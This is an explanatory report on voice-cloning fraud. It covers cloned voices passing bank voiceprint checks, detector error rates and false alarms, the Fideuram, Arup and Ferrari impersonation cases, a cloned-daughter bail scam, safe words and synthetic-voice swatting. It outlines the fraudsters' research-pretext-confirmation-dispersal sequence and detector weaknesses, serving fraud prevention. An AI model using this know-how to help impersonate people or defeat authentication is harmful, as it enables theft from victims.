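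Two more tests followed within weeks. A Guardian journalist in Australia got into their own Centrelink account with synthetic audio and a customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, called voice ID a "highly secure authentication method" and said it applied extra tests when it noticed unusual behaviour, according to the Guardian's article, reposted by the security site CISO2CISO. In April, the Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern used a clone of her voice to pass her bank's voice check and fool her family, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

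The American tests drew attention in Congress. Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate's banking committee, wrote to six large banks to ask what they were doing about cloned voices, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login* reports that Wells Fargo, one of the six, later told reporters that it always requires another check alongside a voiceprint before giving access to an account.

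In a later British test, described in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl called Santander and Halifax from her registered phone number and played a clone that an expert had made from one of her radio interviews. Both banks recognised the number, which served as a second check of sorts, and then accepted the voice. The clone worked through an ordinary tablet as well as through studio speakers. Vahl points out that a criminal would need to steal her phone and keep it unlocked, but that holds only if the bank does more than read the displayed number, which a fraudster can spoof.

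None of these reporters moved money to a stranger. AlterNet's *A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting* summarises a Business Insider test in which a cloned voice obtained an account balance but could not change the PIN or the email address. Cloned voices have passed working systems at several institutions, but these tests cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because each covers one or two accounts and reporters have much less reason to publish a failed attempt.

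*A closer look at a Vice.com account of a synthetic spoof*, by the voice biometrics supplier ID R&D, discloses that the company's own researchers had also fooled the system Vice described. It puts the chance of accepting an ordinary impostor over the telephone at about one in 500, with 5% to 10% of genuine callers rejected. That chance of accepting an impostor is much higher than the marketing of voice as a kind of fingerprint would suggest. It falls to about one in 50,000 for better audio through a mobile app, and is one in a million or better for fingerprints and faces.

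By these figures, a stranger speaking normally has a one in 500 chance of passing a telephone voice check, 20 times the one in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on the first try. At one in 500, about 34 of HSBC UK's 17,000 fraudulent calls would have passed without any cloning.

ID R&D still defends voice checks, arguing that they should be compared with security questions, whose answers criminals can buy. It reports that some fraudsters claim dogs are barking in the background so that the agent will drop the voice check and ask the questions instead. This supports the company's view, because people who avoid a check presumably find it harder than the alternative. Its other argument, that an automated phone line offers little worth stealing, is weaker. By its own account, customers can pay bills there, and Vahl describes a woman who trusted a criminal posing as her bank because he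 knew her recent transactions.

ID R&D also warns that a phone line may transfer a caller to an agent as a verified customer after a check adequate only for hearing a balance. The company says banks add further checks for wire transfers, and it considers banks responsible for always requiring more proof before giving a caller more access.

### Detectors for synthetic speech

Suppliers mainly counter cloning with a second program, an anti-spoofing detector, which judges whether speech is live and human, regardless of who is speaking. Developers train it on labelled examples of genuine and synthetic speech, and it learns to detect traces of synthesis, such as small breaks in the timing of the sound wave or unnatural resonances.

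Nuance supplied Lloyds' voice software, as Biometric Update's *Lloyds Banking Group deploys Nuance voice biometrics* reported. In the same month as the Vice test, *How Gatekeeper biometric authentication detects and beats synthetic voices*, by Nuance vice-president Beranek (2023), advertised a 99% detection rate for synthetic speech. The Vice result may not contradict that figure, since Lloyds said only that it was deploying countermeasures and may not have had this detector running. Nuance later acknowledged that a voice-matching engine without a detector may be vulnerable to synthetic voices.

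A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a program that labelled every caller fake would detect 100% of fakes. Researchers therefore usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine speech it rejects.

Hong and colleagues trained and tested five detectors on speech from the three cloning systems in their experiment. The oldest design had an equal error rate of 12.43%. The best, which combined a network pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages with a classifier built to spot fakes, had a rate of 0.83%. The final test used speakers who were not in the training data, but its fakes came from the same three systems.

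They then tested the best detector on 326 new clips, 157 real and 169 from eight text-to-speech systems absent from its training data. The equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 24.84%, about 30 times higher. That amounts to 39 real clips labelled fake and 42 fake clips labelled real. With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 32%, still far above 0.83%. Many clips came from closed or demonstration-only systems, whose developers may have published their best results, so everyday output from those systems could be easier to detect.

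Changing the language reduced the detector's accuracy much less. The detector was trained on Mandarin, but its equal error rate was 3.48% and 4.59% on two public sets of English fakes. Background noise had a larger effect, raising the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24% when the speech was only ten times as powerful as the noise. Training on artificially distorted clips brought the rate back down to 2.55%.

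Developers can prepare for noise because they know roughly what it sounds like, but they cannot prepare for a synthesis method that nobody has released yet. Hong and colleagues observe that new synthesis designs appear monthly, while retraining a detector takes months or years. Kamel and colleagues similarly judge existing detectors largely reactive, and add that attackers who study a detector can learn to evade it.

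ID R&D notes that the telephone filters out high frequencies that would help detect cloned voices. Goldstein and Sattar (2026) report in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that detectors which do well in the laboratory often lose accuracy with the noise and compression of ordinary calls. Goldstein and Sattar both work for fraud-detection firms, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

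### How many alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a bank runs a detector with an error rate of 0.83% on 10,000 calls, one of which is fake. It will almost certainly catch the fake, but it will also flag about 83 of the 9,999 genuine callers, so about 83 out of 84 alarms will be false.

With an error rate of 24.84%, the detector flags about 2,500 genuine callers and misses the fake one time in four. In general, where p is the share of calls that are fake, f the share of genuine calls flagged and m the share of fakes missed:

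false alarms per fake caught = f × (1 − p) / (p × (1 − m))

The answer depends heavily on p, the share of calls that use synthetic speech, and nobody knows p well. Goldstein and Sattar cite data showing that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Most of those calls probably involved no synthetic speech, so one in 750 is a generous upper estimate for p.

| Share of calls that are fake | Detector's error rate | False alarms per 10,000 calls | False alarms per fake caught |
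|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83% | 83 | 84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24.84% | 2,484 | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 750 | 0.83% | 83 | 6 |
| 1 in 750 | 24.84% | 2,481 | about 250 |

A phone line as busy as HSBC UK's, which handled 8.75 million voice verifications in 2019, would have about 73,000 false alarms a year, or 200 a day, at an error rate of 0.83%.

As with the matching threshold, a bank can move its detector away from the equal-error setting, accepting more missed fakes in return for fewer false alarms. How many more depends on the detector, and the equal error rate alone doesn't show this. The right setting also depends on what the bank does after an alarm. If it blocks the account, 83 false alarms in 10,000 calls are a serious nuisance, but they are probably tolerable if the agent only asks for a code from the customer's phone.

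### Asking the caller to whisper

Another approach makes a fake easier to detect by asking the caller to do something that cloning software handles badly. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested 20 such tasks, called challenges, in *PITCH*. An agent who doubts a caller asks for one chosen at random, such as whispering a sentence or speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. A person can do this at once, but voice-conversion software has to transform the altered speech as it arrives and has usually been trained on normal speech.

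The team recorded 100 people performing the tasks, which gave 18,600 genuine clips, and then converted everyone's speech into everyone else's voice to make 1.6 million fakes. Software scored each clip for degradation:

degradation = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if the clip shows the requested task and 0 if not, W is the share of scripted words lost, and R is the predicted sound quality out of five. The score needs no earlier recording of the customer, so the method also works for callers who have never enrolled.

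To compare the tasks, Mittal and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores worse than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Degradation of fakes | Degradation of genuine clips | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 11% | 5% | 56% |
| Talking over instrumental music | 53% | 17% | 98% |
| Cupping the mouth | 46% | 9% | 97% |
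| Saying foreign words | 47% | 6% | 97% |
| Whispering | 53% | 22% | 92% |
| Sounding happy or sad | 35% | 10% | 82% |
| Reading slowly | 18% | 20% | 55% |
| Clapping while speaking | 22% | 19% | 51% |

The ten best tasks averaged 88.7%, against 56% for ordinary speech. The team dropped the other ten, some because the software could handle them and others because people struggled to do them properly. Only 43% of the genuine recordings of people holding their noses passed human inspection.

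Listeners benefited too, though less than the software did. On a harder set, half of it fake, people working alone were right 72.6% of the time and the software 87.7%. Seeing the software's verdict raised people's accuracy to 79.4%. When the software also decided the 44% of cases that people felt unsure about, accuracy rose to 84.5%. The software alone was still more accurate, but Mittal and colleagues wanted the person on the call to keep control. When the software was wrong, its verdict led people into a mistake in 29.8% of cases.

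An accuracy of 87.7% is too low for checking every caller. If the error rate were the same for real and fake voices, the method would wrongly flag about 1,230 of every 10,000 genuine callers. The team proposes using it on calls that already look suspicious, which makes more sense. If one in ten of those calls were fake, 100 challenges would catch about nine fakes and wrongly flag about 11 genuine callers, and an agent could reasonably act on that.

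The method probably works less well than the experiment suggests, for several reasons. Each fake was made from a single sentence of the target's speech, about four and a half seconds long, whereas Hong and colleagues made their clones from 20 minutes of speech. The clips had twice the sampling rate of a traditional phone call. The most effective task, talking over music, requires a second device to play the music, and the team left that task out of the smartphone recordings as unrealistic.

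The tasks also go out of date. An earlier study tested nine challenges against an older voice converter. Six of those that worked then were of little use against the newer converter that Mittal and colleagues tested. That converter is now old too, and a bank that adopted the method would have to keep retesting its tasks against the tools fraudsters could currently get. A challenge also exposes only synthetic speech. An impostor who phones in their own voice can whisper when asked, so the bank still has to establish who the caller is.

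### Demonstrations and thefts

All the successful attacks on voiceprint lines described so far were demonstrations by journalists or suppliers. The banks that commented reported no thefts of this kind. Lloyds said in 2023 that it had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers, and that fraudsters found other methods more attractive. Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID.

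These statements are less reassuring than they sound. When a clone passes the check, the bank records a successful verification, and the call looks like any other unless the bank keeps the recording and examines it. A customer who later disputes a payment may not know how the thief got in. Banks also have little reason to publicise a failure. Even so, Lloyds' explanation is plausible, because a criminal who can persuade customers to make payments themselves does not need to defeat the software.

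Known attacks with cloned voices have mostly targeted people rather than voice-matching software. *Voice deepfakes are coming for your bank balance* (2023) reports that Clive Kabatznik, an investor in Florida, phoned his representative at Bank of America about a large transfer he was planning. Someone then called the banker using a synthetic copy of Kabatznik's voice and tried to get the money sent elsewhere. Kamel and colleagues cite three corporate frauds as proof that weaknesses in voice authentication already cause large losses, but in all three the criminals deceived employees, and no matching software was involved.

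Banks have largely kept their voiceprint lines. Lloyds and AIB were still inviting customers to enrol in 2026, as was Centrelink. But some suppliers have left the business. Amazon closed its caller-authentication service on 20 May 2026, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025), the fraud consultant Simon Marchand blames Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. If he is right, the closure is poor evidence about cloning. ValidSoft, a competitor, says Nuance's owner, Microsoft, has also announced an end to Gatekeeper, the product Beranek was promoting.

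Criminals in Britain are using cloned voices in a way that avoids the voiceprint check. National Trading Standards first warned about the "lifestyle survey" calls involved in early 2026, in *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims' voices cloned*. The caller asks seemingly harmless questions to collect personal, health and financial details. Criminals then use a clone of the victim's voice to fake consent to a direct debit, which lets a company collect money from a bank account, often repeatedly. Other gangs appear to receive or buy the details, and victims often do not notice the payments.

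This fraud is much easier than passing a bank's voice check. The business that hears the supposed consent has probably never spoken to the victim and has no voiceprint to compare the voice with, so any convincing voice of roughly the right age might do. A clone may help later, if the victim complains and the company plays back a recording that sounds just like them.

National Trading Standards gives no count of cases or losses that involved cloning. Its *Annual Report 2025-2026* credits Operation Derdap, a campaign against cold-calling fraud more broadly, with identifying 42,609 victims and getting payment services withdrawn from more than 100 criminal enterprises, but most of those cases may have involved no synthetic speech. The weakness it identifies is in the direct debit rules, which let criminals submit and reissue instructions without the customer's knowledge and bypass the banks'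 fraud systems. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, has agreed to tighten its guidance for the companies that process these payments.

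## Fraud against companies with cloned executives and advisers

Fraudsters who target a company don't need to defeat the bank's checks if they can persuade the staff who make payments, or someone those staff obey. They took the €95 million this way in February 2026 from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two people familiar with the matter. The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story, and most Italian accounts follow its version. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

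### Three days at Fideuram

The fraud began with a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini. It seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the message said the transfers had to go through Fideuram's treasury for technical reasons. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives a more detailed account based on a seizure decree from the Court of Milan. It says the false Messina claimed to be buying a foreign bank and wanted Fideuram to pay so that news of the deal would not leak.

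Molesini noticed that the number was not the one he had for Messina, but the sender's familiar tone and references persuaded him. The sum was also believable. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), nearly €100 million is normal for a deal of this kind and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion.

A caller who appeared to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction by phone. Reuters' sources say the voice was generated by AI. According to Il Giornale, the callers imitated Paolo Nastasi, who runs A&O Shearman's Italian practice. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised the voice, but the real Nastasi was not involved. The false lawyer also asked for a signed confidentiality agreement, and sent eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead and a power of attorney that Intesa's management appeared to have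 signed.

Molesini then told his finance department to pay. According to Williams, the head of finance had by then also received a WhatsApp message, in which someone posing as the chief executive told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent, confidential transfers. When Molesini got in touch, his request seemed to the head of finance to confirm the message.

The payments went out over three days. The amount for 24 February in the table is the decree's total of €95.18 million minus the other payments.

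| Date | Payments | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | €4.98 million | A Portuguese company with an account at Banco BPI |
| 24 February | 6 | about €47.6 million | Other Portuguese companies |
| 25 February | 4 | €42.565 million | One company with an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong |

The payments were first flagged as suspicious on 25 February. Williams reports that Banco BPI alerted Fideuram, while Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's own checks. If Williams is right, the first people to doubt the payments worked at a bank that had seen only the transfers and had not heard the fraudsters' story.

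Fideuram got back everything it had sent to Hong Kong that day. The money sent to Portugal had left a day or two earlier, and about three quarters of it is missing. Investigators believe it passed through foreign accounts and payment firms before the fraudsters converted it into cryptocurrency. Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. Milan prosecutors are investigating a 48-year-old Israeli citizen and looking for the rest of the gang.

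### How much is missing

Reuters' sources said roughly €53 million had been recovered and about €36 million was missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. A day later, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported that €59 million had been recovered. That figure would account for the remaining €6 million, but the only recoveries the article lists are €13 million in Portugal and "over 40 million" in China.

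The decree's figures, as Williams reports them, are consistent. Fideuram recovered €42.565 million from Hong Kong and a further €13.1 million is frozen at Banco BPI, which leaves about €39.5 million missing. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same loss. The lower figure of €36 million may be only the part that investigators traced into cryptocurrency, since il Giornale's first article describes "at least" €36 million as already converted.

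Reuters' sources said the foreign bank accounts were mainly in China and Hong Kong, but according to the decree, about 55% of the money went to Portuguese companies first.

### Two channels, one group of fraudsters

Molesini received a written request and a phone confirmation from two people who seemed to work for different organisations, but the fraudsters had both sent the message and placed the call. A confirmation is only useful if it would probably not arrive when the request is false, and this one would have arrived either way. Molesini would have had a real check if he had phoned Messina on the number he already had.

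The fraudsters used the same method on the head of finance, who received a false message from above and a matching request from Molesini. This time the confirmation came from the real chairman, so software that detects synthetic speech would have found nothing wrong. Two senior people took part in the payment, as they would in a company that requires two approvals, but both relied on the same invented deal.

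It is less certain that the voice was a clone. Reuters attributes this claim to its sources and reports no recording or technical analysis, and Il Post repeats it as Corriere's reconstruction. The accounts also differ on whose voice the fraudsters imitated. The headline of Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), which carries the opening of a report by Il Fatto Quotidiano, attributes the call to Intesa's chief executive. Cloning is still a likely explanation if Molesini knew Nastasi as well as il Giornale suggests, because a human mimic would have found it hard to fool him.

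The call probably mattered most to Molesini, who had reason to doubt the message and soon afterwards heard a voice he trusted. It mattered less to the head of finance: no account describes him hearing a cloned voice, and Williams treats the text message he received as the decisive confirmation.

Milan prosecutors are investigating two similar cases, and il Giornale reports that cloned voices are central to both. In May 2026 a manager at one bank authorised payments of about €24 million, which moved through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of the money in Barcelona. A smaller bank lost about €2 million. La Stampa identifies the victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. Prosecutors have not linked the three investigations.

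### A sequence older than cloning

These frauds follow much the same sequence. The fraudsters research who can order a payment, who carries it out and which outsider both would trust. They then invent a pretext, very often an acquisition, because real acquisitions are secret and can require large payments to unfamiliar companies at short notice. Secrecy stops the victim from asking colleagues, and urgency discourages them from stopping to think. The fraudsters then provide confirmation from a lawyer, a second executive or a document. Once the victim makes the transfer, they disperse the money through several countries faster than banks can recall it.

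Gangs used this sequence before voices were easy to clone. Williams describes a ring that posed as executives and persuaded employees to send more than a million dollars for "secret" takeovers. One member received a 43-month sentence in the US in 2018.

Il Giornale also lists the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont, which lost €18 million, among the earlier victims. India's Economic Times reported in January 2019 that the fraudsters had targeted the group's Indian subsidiary. They sent emails in the chief executive's name, then held conference calls about a confidential acquisition in China, with different people playing the chief executive, a Swiss lawyer and other senior figures. The fraud was similar to the one at Fideuram, though apparently carried out with human actors.

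A cloned voice therefore improves one step of the sequence, the confirmation. An actor can impersonate an executive whom the victim has rarely heard, particularly on a poor conference line. Cloning also makes it possible to imitate someone the victim speaks to every week, which is much harder for an actor.

### The British energy firm and the $35 million transfer

The first widely reported case with a supposedly cloned voice was in 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported that the head of a British energy firm had taken a call from a man who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The British executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech, and sent the money.

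The fraudsters called twice more. On the second call they claimed that the parent company had reimbursed the payment, and on the third they asked for another payment. The executive refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. He seems to have found no fault with the voice. By the time he refused, the first payment had moved from Hungary to Mexico and elsewhere.

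The evidence for cloning in this case is weak. It comes from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, who believed the criminals had used commercial software. He tested this by recording his own voice with one such product, and thought the copy sounded real. His test showed that a clone was possible in 2019, but a good mimic could also have made the calls, and the police had no suspect to question.

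The next case, a $35 million theft, was much larger. Forbes reported it in 2021 from a US court filing about a request by the authorities of the United Arab Emirates for American help in tracing the money. The filing describes the branch manager of a "victim company", and Forbes places the branch in Hong Kong and the parent company in Japan. Later accounts often describe the victim instead as a bank manager in Hong Kong or the Emirates.

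In January 2020 the branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the company's director. The caller said the company was about to make an acquisition and that a lawyer would coordinate it. The manager then received emails from the supposed director and lawyer, including a letter authorising the lawyer to act, and sent the money to several accounts. The Emirati authorities identified at least 17 people involved and traced about $400,000 to the United States.

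The method was almost the same as at Fideuram six years later, with an executive, a lawyer and a letter of authority all supporting a secret purchase. In 2020, however, the request came in the imitated voice and the lawyer confirmed it by email, whereas at Fideuram the request came by text and was confirmed in the lawyer's voice.

Based on the Emirati investigation, the filing says the director's voice was imitated with "deep voice" technology, but it does not explain how the investigators established this. An official finding is better evidence than an insurer's opinion, but nobody outside the investigation can check it without the recording or the software. The documents probably mattered as much as the voice, because the manager needed account numbers and a reason to pay a stranger. A call to the director's known number would have exposed the fraud.

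### A meeting full of fakes

Il Post compares the Fideuram case with a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that cost $25 million. The victim was Arup, a British engineering firm, which confirmed this in May 2024, though Il Post describes it as a financial institution. An employee received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected fraud, but was then invited to a video conference where the company's finance chief appeared to confirm the request.

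The Hong Kong police added that everyone else in the meeting was also fake. The fraudsters had made the video in advance from public footage of Arup staff. They asked the employee to introduce himself, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, which avoided any real conversation. The employee then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only when he asked head office about it.

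The evidence of synthetic media is stronger here than in the earlier cases, because an actor on the phone can imitate a voice but cannot easily imitate several colleagues' faces on a screen. The contribution of the voices is harder to judge. The meeting removed the employee's doubts about the message, but he saw familiar people agreeing with one another as well as hearing them. He also joined through a link the fraudsters had supplied. Asking head office exposed the fraud afterwards, and would have prevented it if done beforehand.

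### Ministers and officials

Fraudsters also imitate people outside the victim's organisation whose authority the victim is unlikely to question. In early 2025 wealthy Italian business people received calls in the name of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto. The caller asked for money to free hostages in the Middle East and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Italian prosecutors recovered almost all of it.

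Reuters reports that the fraudsters used AI to mimic the minister's voice. Il Giornale refers only to "a false Guido Crosetto" and treats the cloned voice at Fideuram as a step beyond earlier cases, including this one. Moratti, like most Italians, would have known the minister's voice from television, which would have made it easier to imitate convincingly than a colleague's.

The story could withstand most questions because hostage negotiations are secret, a government might well deny paying ransom, and a promised refund made the risk seem small. Crosetto said he learned of the scheme when a friend rang to ask why his office wanted a phone number. Moratti also needed to ask the minister directly.

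In the United States, the impostors mostly wanted access to accounts. The FBI warned in May 2025 that, since April, people posing as senior officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages, often to current or former officials. After gaining some trust, they sent a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another app and used it to get into the target's account. A stolen account gives the fraudsters real contacts and a real sender's name, which they can use in a later fraud.

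In July 2025 the Washington Post and AP reported on a State Department cable about someone who had impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. An official told AP that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

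### Attempts that failed

Bloomberg reported that an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages in July 2024 that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender opened in a familiar way, writing from an unknown number about a large acquisition, saying a lawyer would send a confidentiality agreement and demanding discretion. The executive then received a phone call. The caller, posing as Vigna with a convincing southern Italian accent, said he wanted to discuss a currency transaction that was too sensitive for his usual number.

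The executive noticed a slight mechanical tone in some of the words. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days before. The caller hung up. The attack had reached the stage at which the energy firm's boss and Fideuram's chairman complied, but a question that only the real Vigna could answer stopped it. The odd tone prompted the question, but an executive who noticed nothing odd could have asked it too.

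Such a question works only if the fraudster cannot find the answer. A book mentioned in conversation is a better choice than one mentioned in an email, because gangs of this kind sometimes read the company's email.

Fraudsters targeted the advertising group WPP in the same year. According to the Guardian, they opened a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting that seemed to include him and another senior executive. They played a cloned voice and footage from YouTube, and posed as Read off camera in the meeting's chat window. They asked the head of one of WPP's agencies to set up a new business, in an attempt to get money and personal details. The attempt failed, and Read credited the vigilance of his staff, including the executive the fraudsters had approached. WPP did not publish what made that executive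 suspicious, so it is unclear which check worked.

LastPass, which makes password software, gave more detail about an attempt in April 2024. An employee received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail from someone who imitated the chief executive's voice. The employee found it odd that the boss would use WhatsApp for company business, recognised the pressure to act quickly as a common sign of fraud, ignored the messages and told the security team. LastPass's description of the voice as a deepfake is easier to believe because the voicemail gave the company a recording, which victims of live calls usually lack.

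The LastPass employee could see that the contact came through the wrong channel without judging how well the caller imitated the boss. Molesini had a similar clue in the unfamiliar number, but senior people at many companies message one another on personal phones. An unusual channel is a warning only where staff normally keep to the official ones.

Companies that stop an attack have more reason to talk about it than companies that pay, and the attempts reported in the press tend to involve an alert employee who stopped them. These reports cannot be used to estimate how often employees refuse, but they show that an employee can refuse without recognising that the voice is fake.

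## False emergencies: cloned relatives and hoax calls to the police

Some fraudsters and hoaxers invent emergencies so that the listener will act before checking. A mother who hears what sounds like her daughter sobbing after a car crash, or a police call-taker who is told that a gunman is inside a school, believes that an hour's delay could be disastrous. A clerk who doubts a call from the boss, by contrast, can hold the payment for an hour and lose little.

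### Fifteen thousand dollars in a box

In 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a recently retired woman in Dover, Florida, got a call from a crying young woman who sounded like her daughter, April Monroe. According to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), the caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting at the wheel, and that the police had taken her phone. A man claiming to be her lawyer then said the daughter was in custody and needed $15,000 in cash for bail. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying it could affect her daughter's credit.

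Brightwell withdrew the money, put it in a box as instructed and gave it to a driver who came to the house. A caller then told her that the unborn child had died and that the family would agree not to sue in return for a further $30,000.

Brightwell did not pay the second sum because the family reached the real Monroe, who had been at work all along. WFLA reports that a family friend was on the phone with Brightwell's grandson and then rang Brightwell with Monroe on the line. In The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice*, the grandson realised it was a fraud when Monroe, his mother, texted him on her lunch break. Neither account suggests that anyone noticed a fault in the voice.

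The crying voice only gave the bad news, while the man handled the instructions and questions. A gang that works this way does not need live voice conversion, since a few sentences prepared in advance would be enough. Because the daughter's phone had supposedly been confiscated, ringing her seemed pointless, and the warning about her credit kept Brightwell from confiding in the bank teller, who might have recognised the scam. The gang took cash, which a bank cannot recall.

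### Was the voice a clone?

There is little evidence that software made the voice. Brightwell was certain she had heard her daughter, and the family believes the gang copied Monroe's voice from videos on social media. FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* attributes the impersonation to AI in its headline, but reports that detectives had not publicly confirmed its use. None of the three news accounts mentions a recording of the call.

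They also disagree about the caller's number. WFLA says it looked like the daughter's, whereas FOX 13 News says the caller explained that she was ringing from a different phone because hers had been confiscated. If the gang spoofed the daughter's number, Brightwell would have expected to hear her daughter when she answered; otherwise, the voice and the story had to persuade her on their own.

The crying convinced Brightwell most. "I know my daughter's cry," she told WFLA. People seldom post videos of themselves sobbing, so cloning software would probably have had to produce the cry without a recording of it. Voice conversion handled emotional speech badly in the tests by Mittal and colleagues. But sobbing can hide such faults, because it breaks up the words and distorts the pitch a mother would recognise. An accomplice crying in her own voice might also have fooled Brightwell once she believed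 her daughter was calling.

Cloning is still a reasonable guess, since Barrington and colleagues made convincing clones from short samples. But this case is better evidence of how the fraud works than of how often it involves cloning.

### The family safe word

Brightwell's family now advises others to agree on a private code word that anyone ringing for help must give. If the caller can't give it, the listener should hang up and ring the relative directly. The listener is then relying on what the caller knows instead of how they sound. A scammer can use software to clone a voice from public videos, but can't learn the code word from them if the family has never said it in public.

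An agreed code word works only if a frightened person remembers to use it. Monroe later said of her mother's state of mind, "After you hear your child in distress, all logic is out the window." Monroe's son was in the house throughout and panicked as badly as his grandmother, so a second listener was no safeguard. A parent who agreed on a word months earlier may not think of it until the driver has left.

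A fraudster can also give a believable reason for not knowing the password. A daughter who has just been in a crash might well be too shocked to remember it. In Brightwell's case, the crying voice soon gave way to a lawyer, whom nobody would expect to know a family password. The rule protects the family only if they refuse to pay no matter what the excuse is, and they will find that hard because the excuse could be true. Voice-matching software also sometimes rejects a genuine customer, but here a parent has to decide to reject someone who may be their child.

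Families can also give away their safe word. A thief who gets into one relative's messages may find it there, or a desperate parent may ask the caller "Is it Biscuit?", and the caller only has to say yes. Once anyone has said the word during a fraudulent call, the family needs a new one. None of the people recommending safe words in these reports cites a trial of how many families remember theirs under pressure.

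*Beware of New Voice Cloning Technology Scams*, from Florida's attorney general, tells people to hang up and ring the relative on a number they already know, which needs no preparation. Monroe had her phone with her, since she sent a text at lunch, so a call would probably have reached her or at least rung the phone that police supposedly had. If a relative doesn't answer, the family can try a colleague or a friend, as the friend in WFLA's account did. The safe word is most useful when nobody can reach the relative, or when the relative really is ringing from a stranger's phone.

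### Hoax emergencies before synthetic speech

Swatting puts a stranger in the position Brightwell was in. Someone reports a shooting, a bomb or a hostage-taking that isn't happening, and the police send armed officers to the address. According to PolitiFact, swatting has become more mainstream since 2008. In *Sighting in Swatting*, Garrett (2009) was already suggesting ways for police agencies to counter it.

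Swatters could hide their voices long before they had good speech software. Bookman (2013) reported that investigators struggled to trace hoaxes placed through prepaid phones, internet calling services and relay services. In a relay call, an operator reads aloud what a deaf caller types, so when a swatter uses the service, the police hear only the operator's voice.

Hoax callers could also make calls in bulk. NPR (2022) followed one internet phone number that reached 125 places, sometimes dialling again four seconds after hanging up. Of those places, 92% were schools, police, fire departments and emergency dispatchers. The caller targeted a few states at a time, ringing only North Carolina and Ohio on 5 April, and only Louisiana, New Mexico and Arizona on 21 April. NPR's account of the dialling does not establish whether the voice was human.

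Police descriptions of a later wave of similar calls suggest that the callers were human. McLaughlin (2023) reported that officers heard a foreign accent and that callers described a classroom and a teacher that did not exist. At Hastings High School in Nebraska, this mistake made dispatchers suspicious at once. An artificial voice could have removed the accent, but it would not have corrected the false details.

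### Torswats

The best documented swatter to use artificial voices sold his services on the messaging app Telegram under the name Torswats. In 2023 Vice reported that he charged $75 to shut down a school and $50 for an "extreme swatting", in which police would handcuff the victim and search the house. He took payment in cryptocurrency and offered returning customers a discount.

Torswats posted at least 35 recordings of his calls, and all but two seemed to use synthetic speech. Most had a male voice, and several had a female one. The numbers in the file names went up to 170, so he may have made many more. He could apparently change what the voice said almost in real time, since it answered when operators asked for a name or a location.

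One February call concerned Hempstead High School in Dubuque, Iowa. A panicked male voice said he wanted to confess to a crime and had placed explosives inside a school. When the operator asked "You did what?!", the voice repeated the claim, then gave the school's name and address. The school locked down, and police searched it but found nothing. Authorities charged a 16-year-old who allegedly ordered the threats.

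The evidence of synthetic speech is much stronger here than in the Brightwell case. Reporters could listen to the recordings, and a Dubuque police spokesman confirmed that the calls used "an automated or synthesized voice". Nobody has publicly identified the software, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 524*. Torswats did not need to sound like any particular person, so the software could have been an ordinary text-to-speech program.

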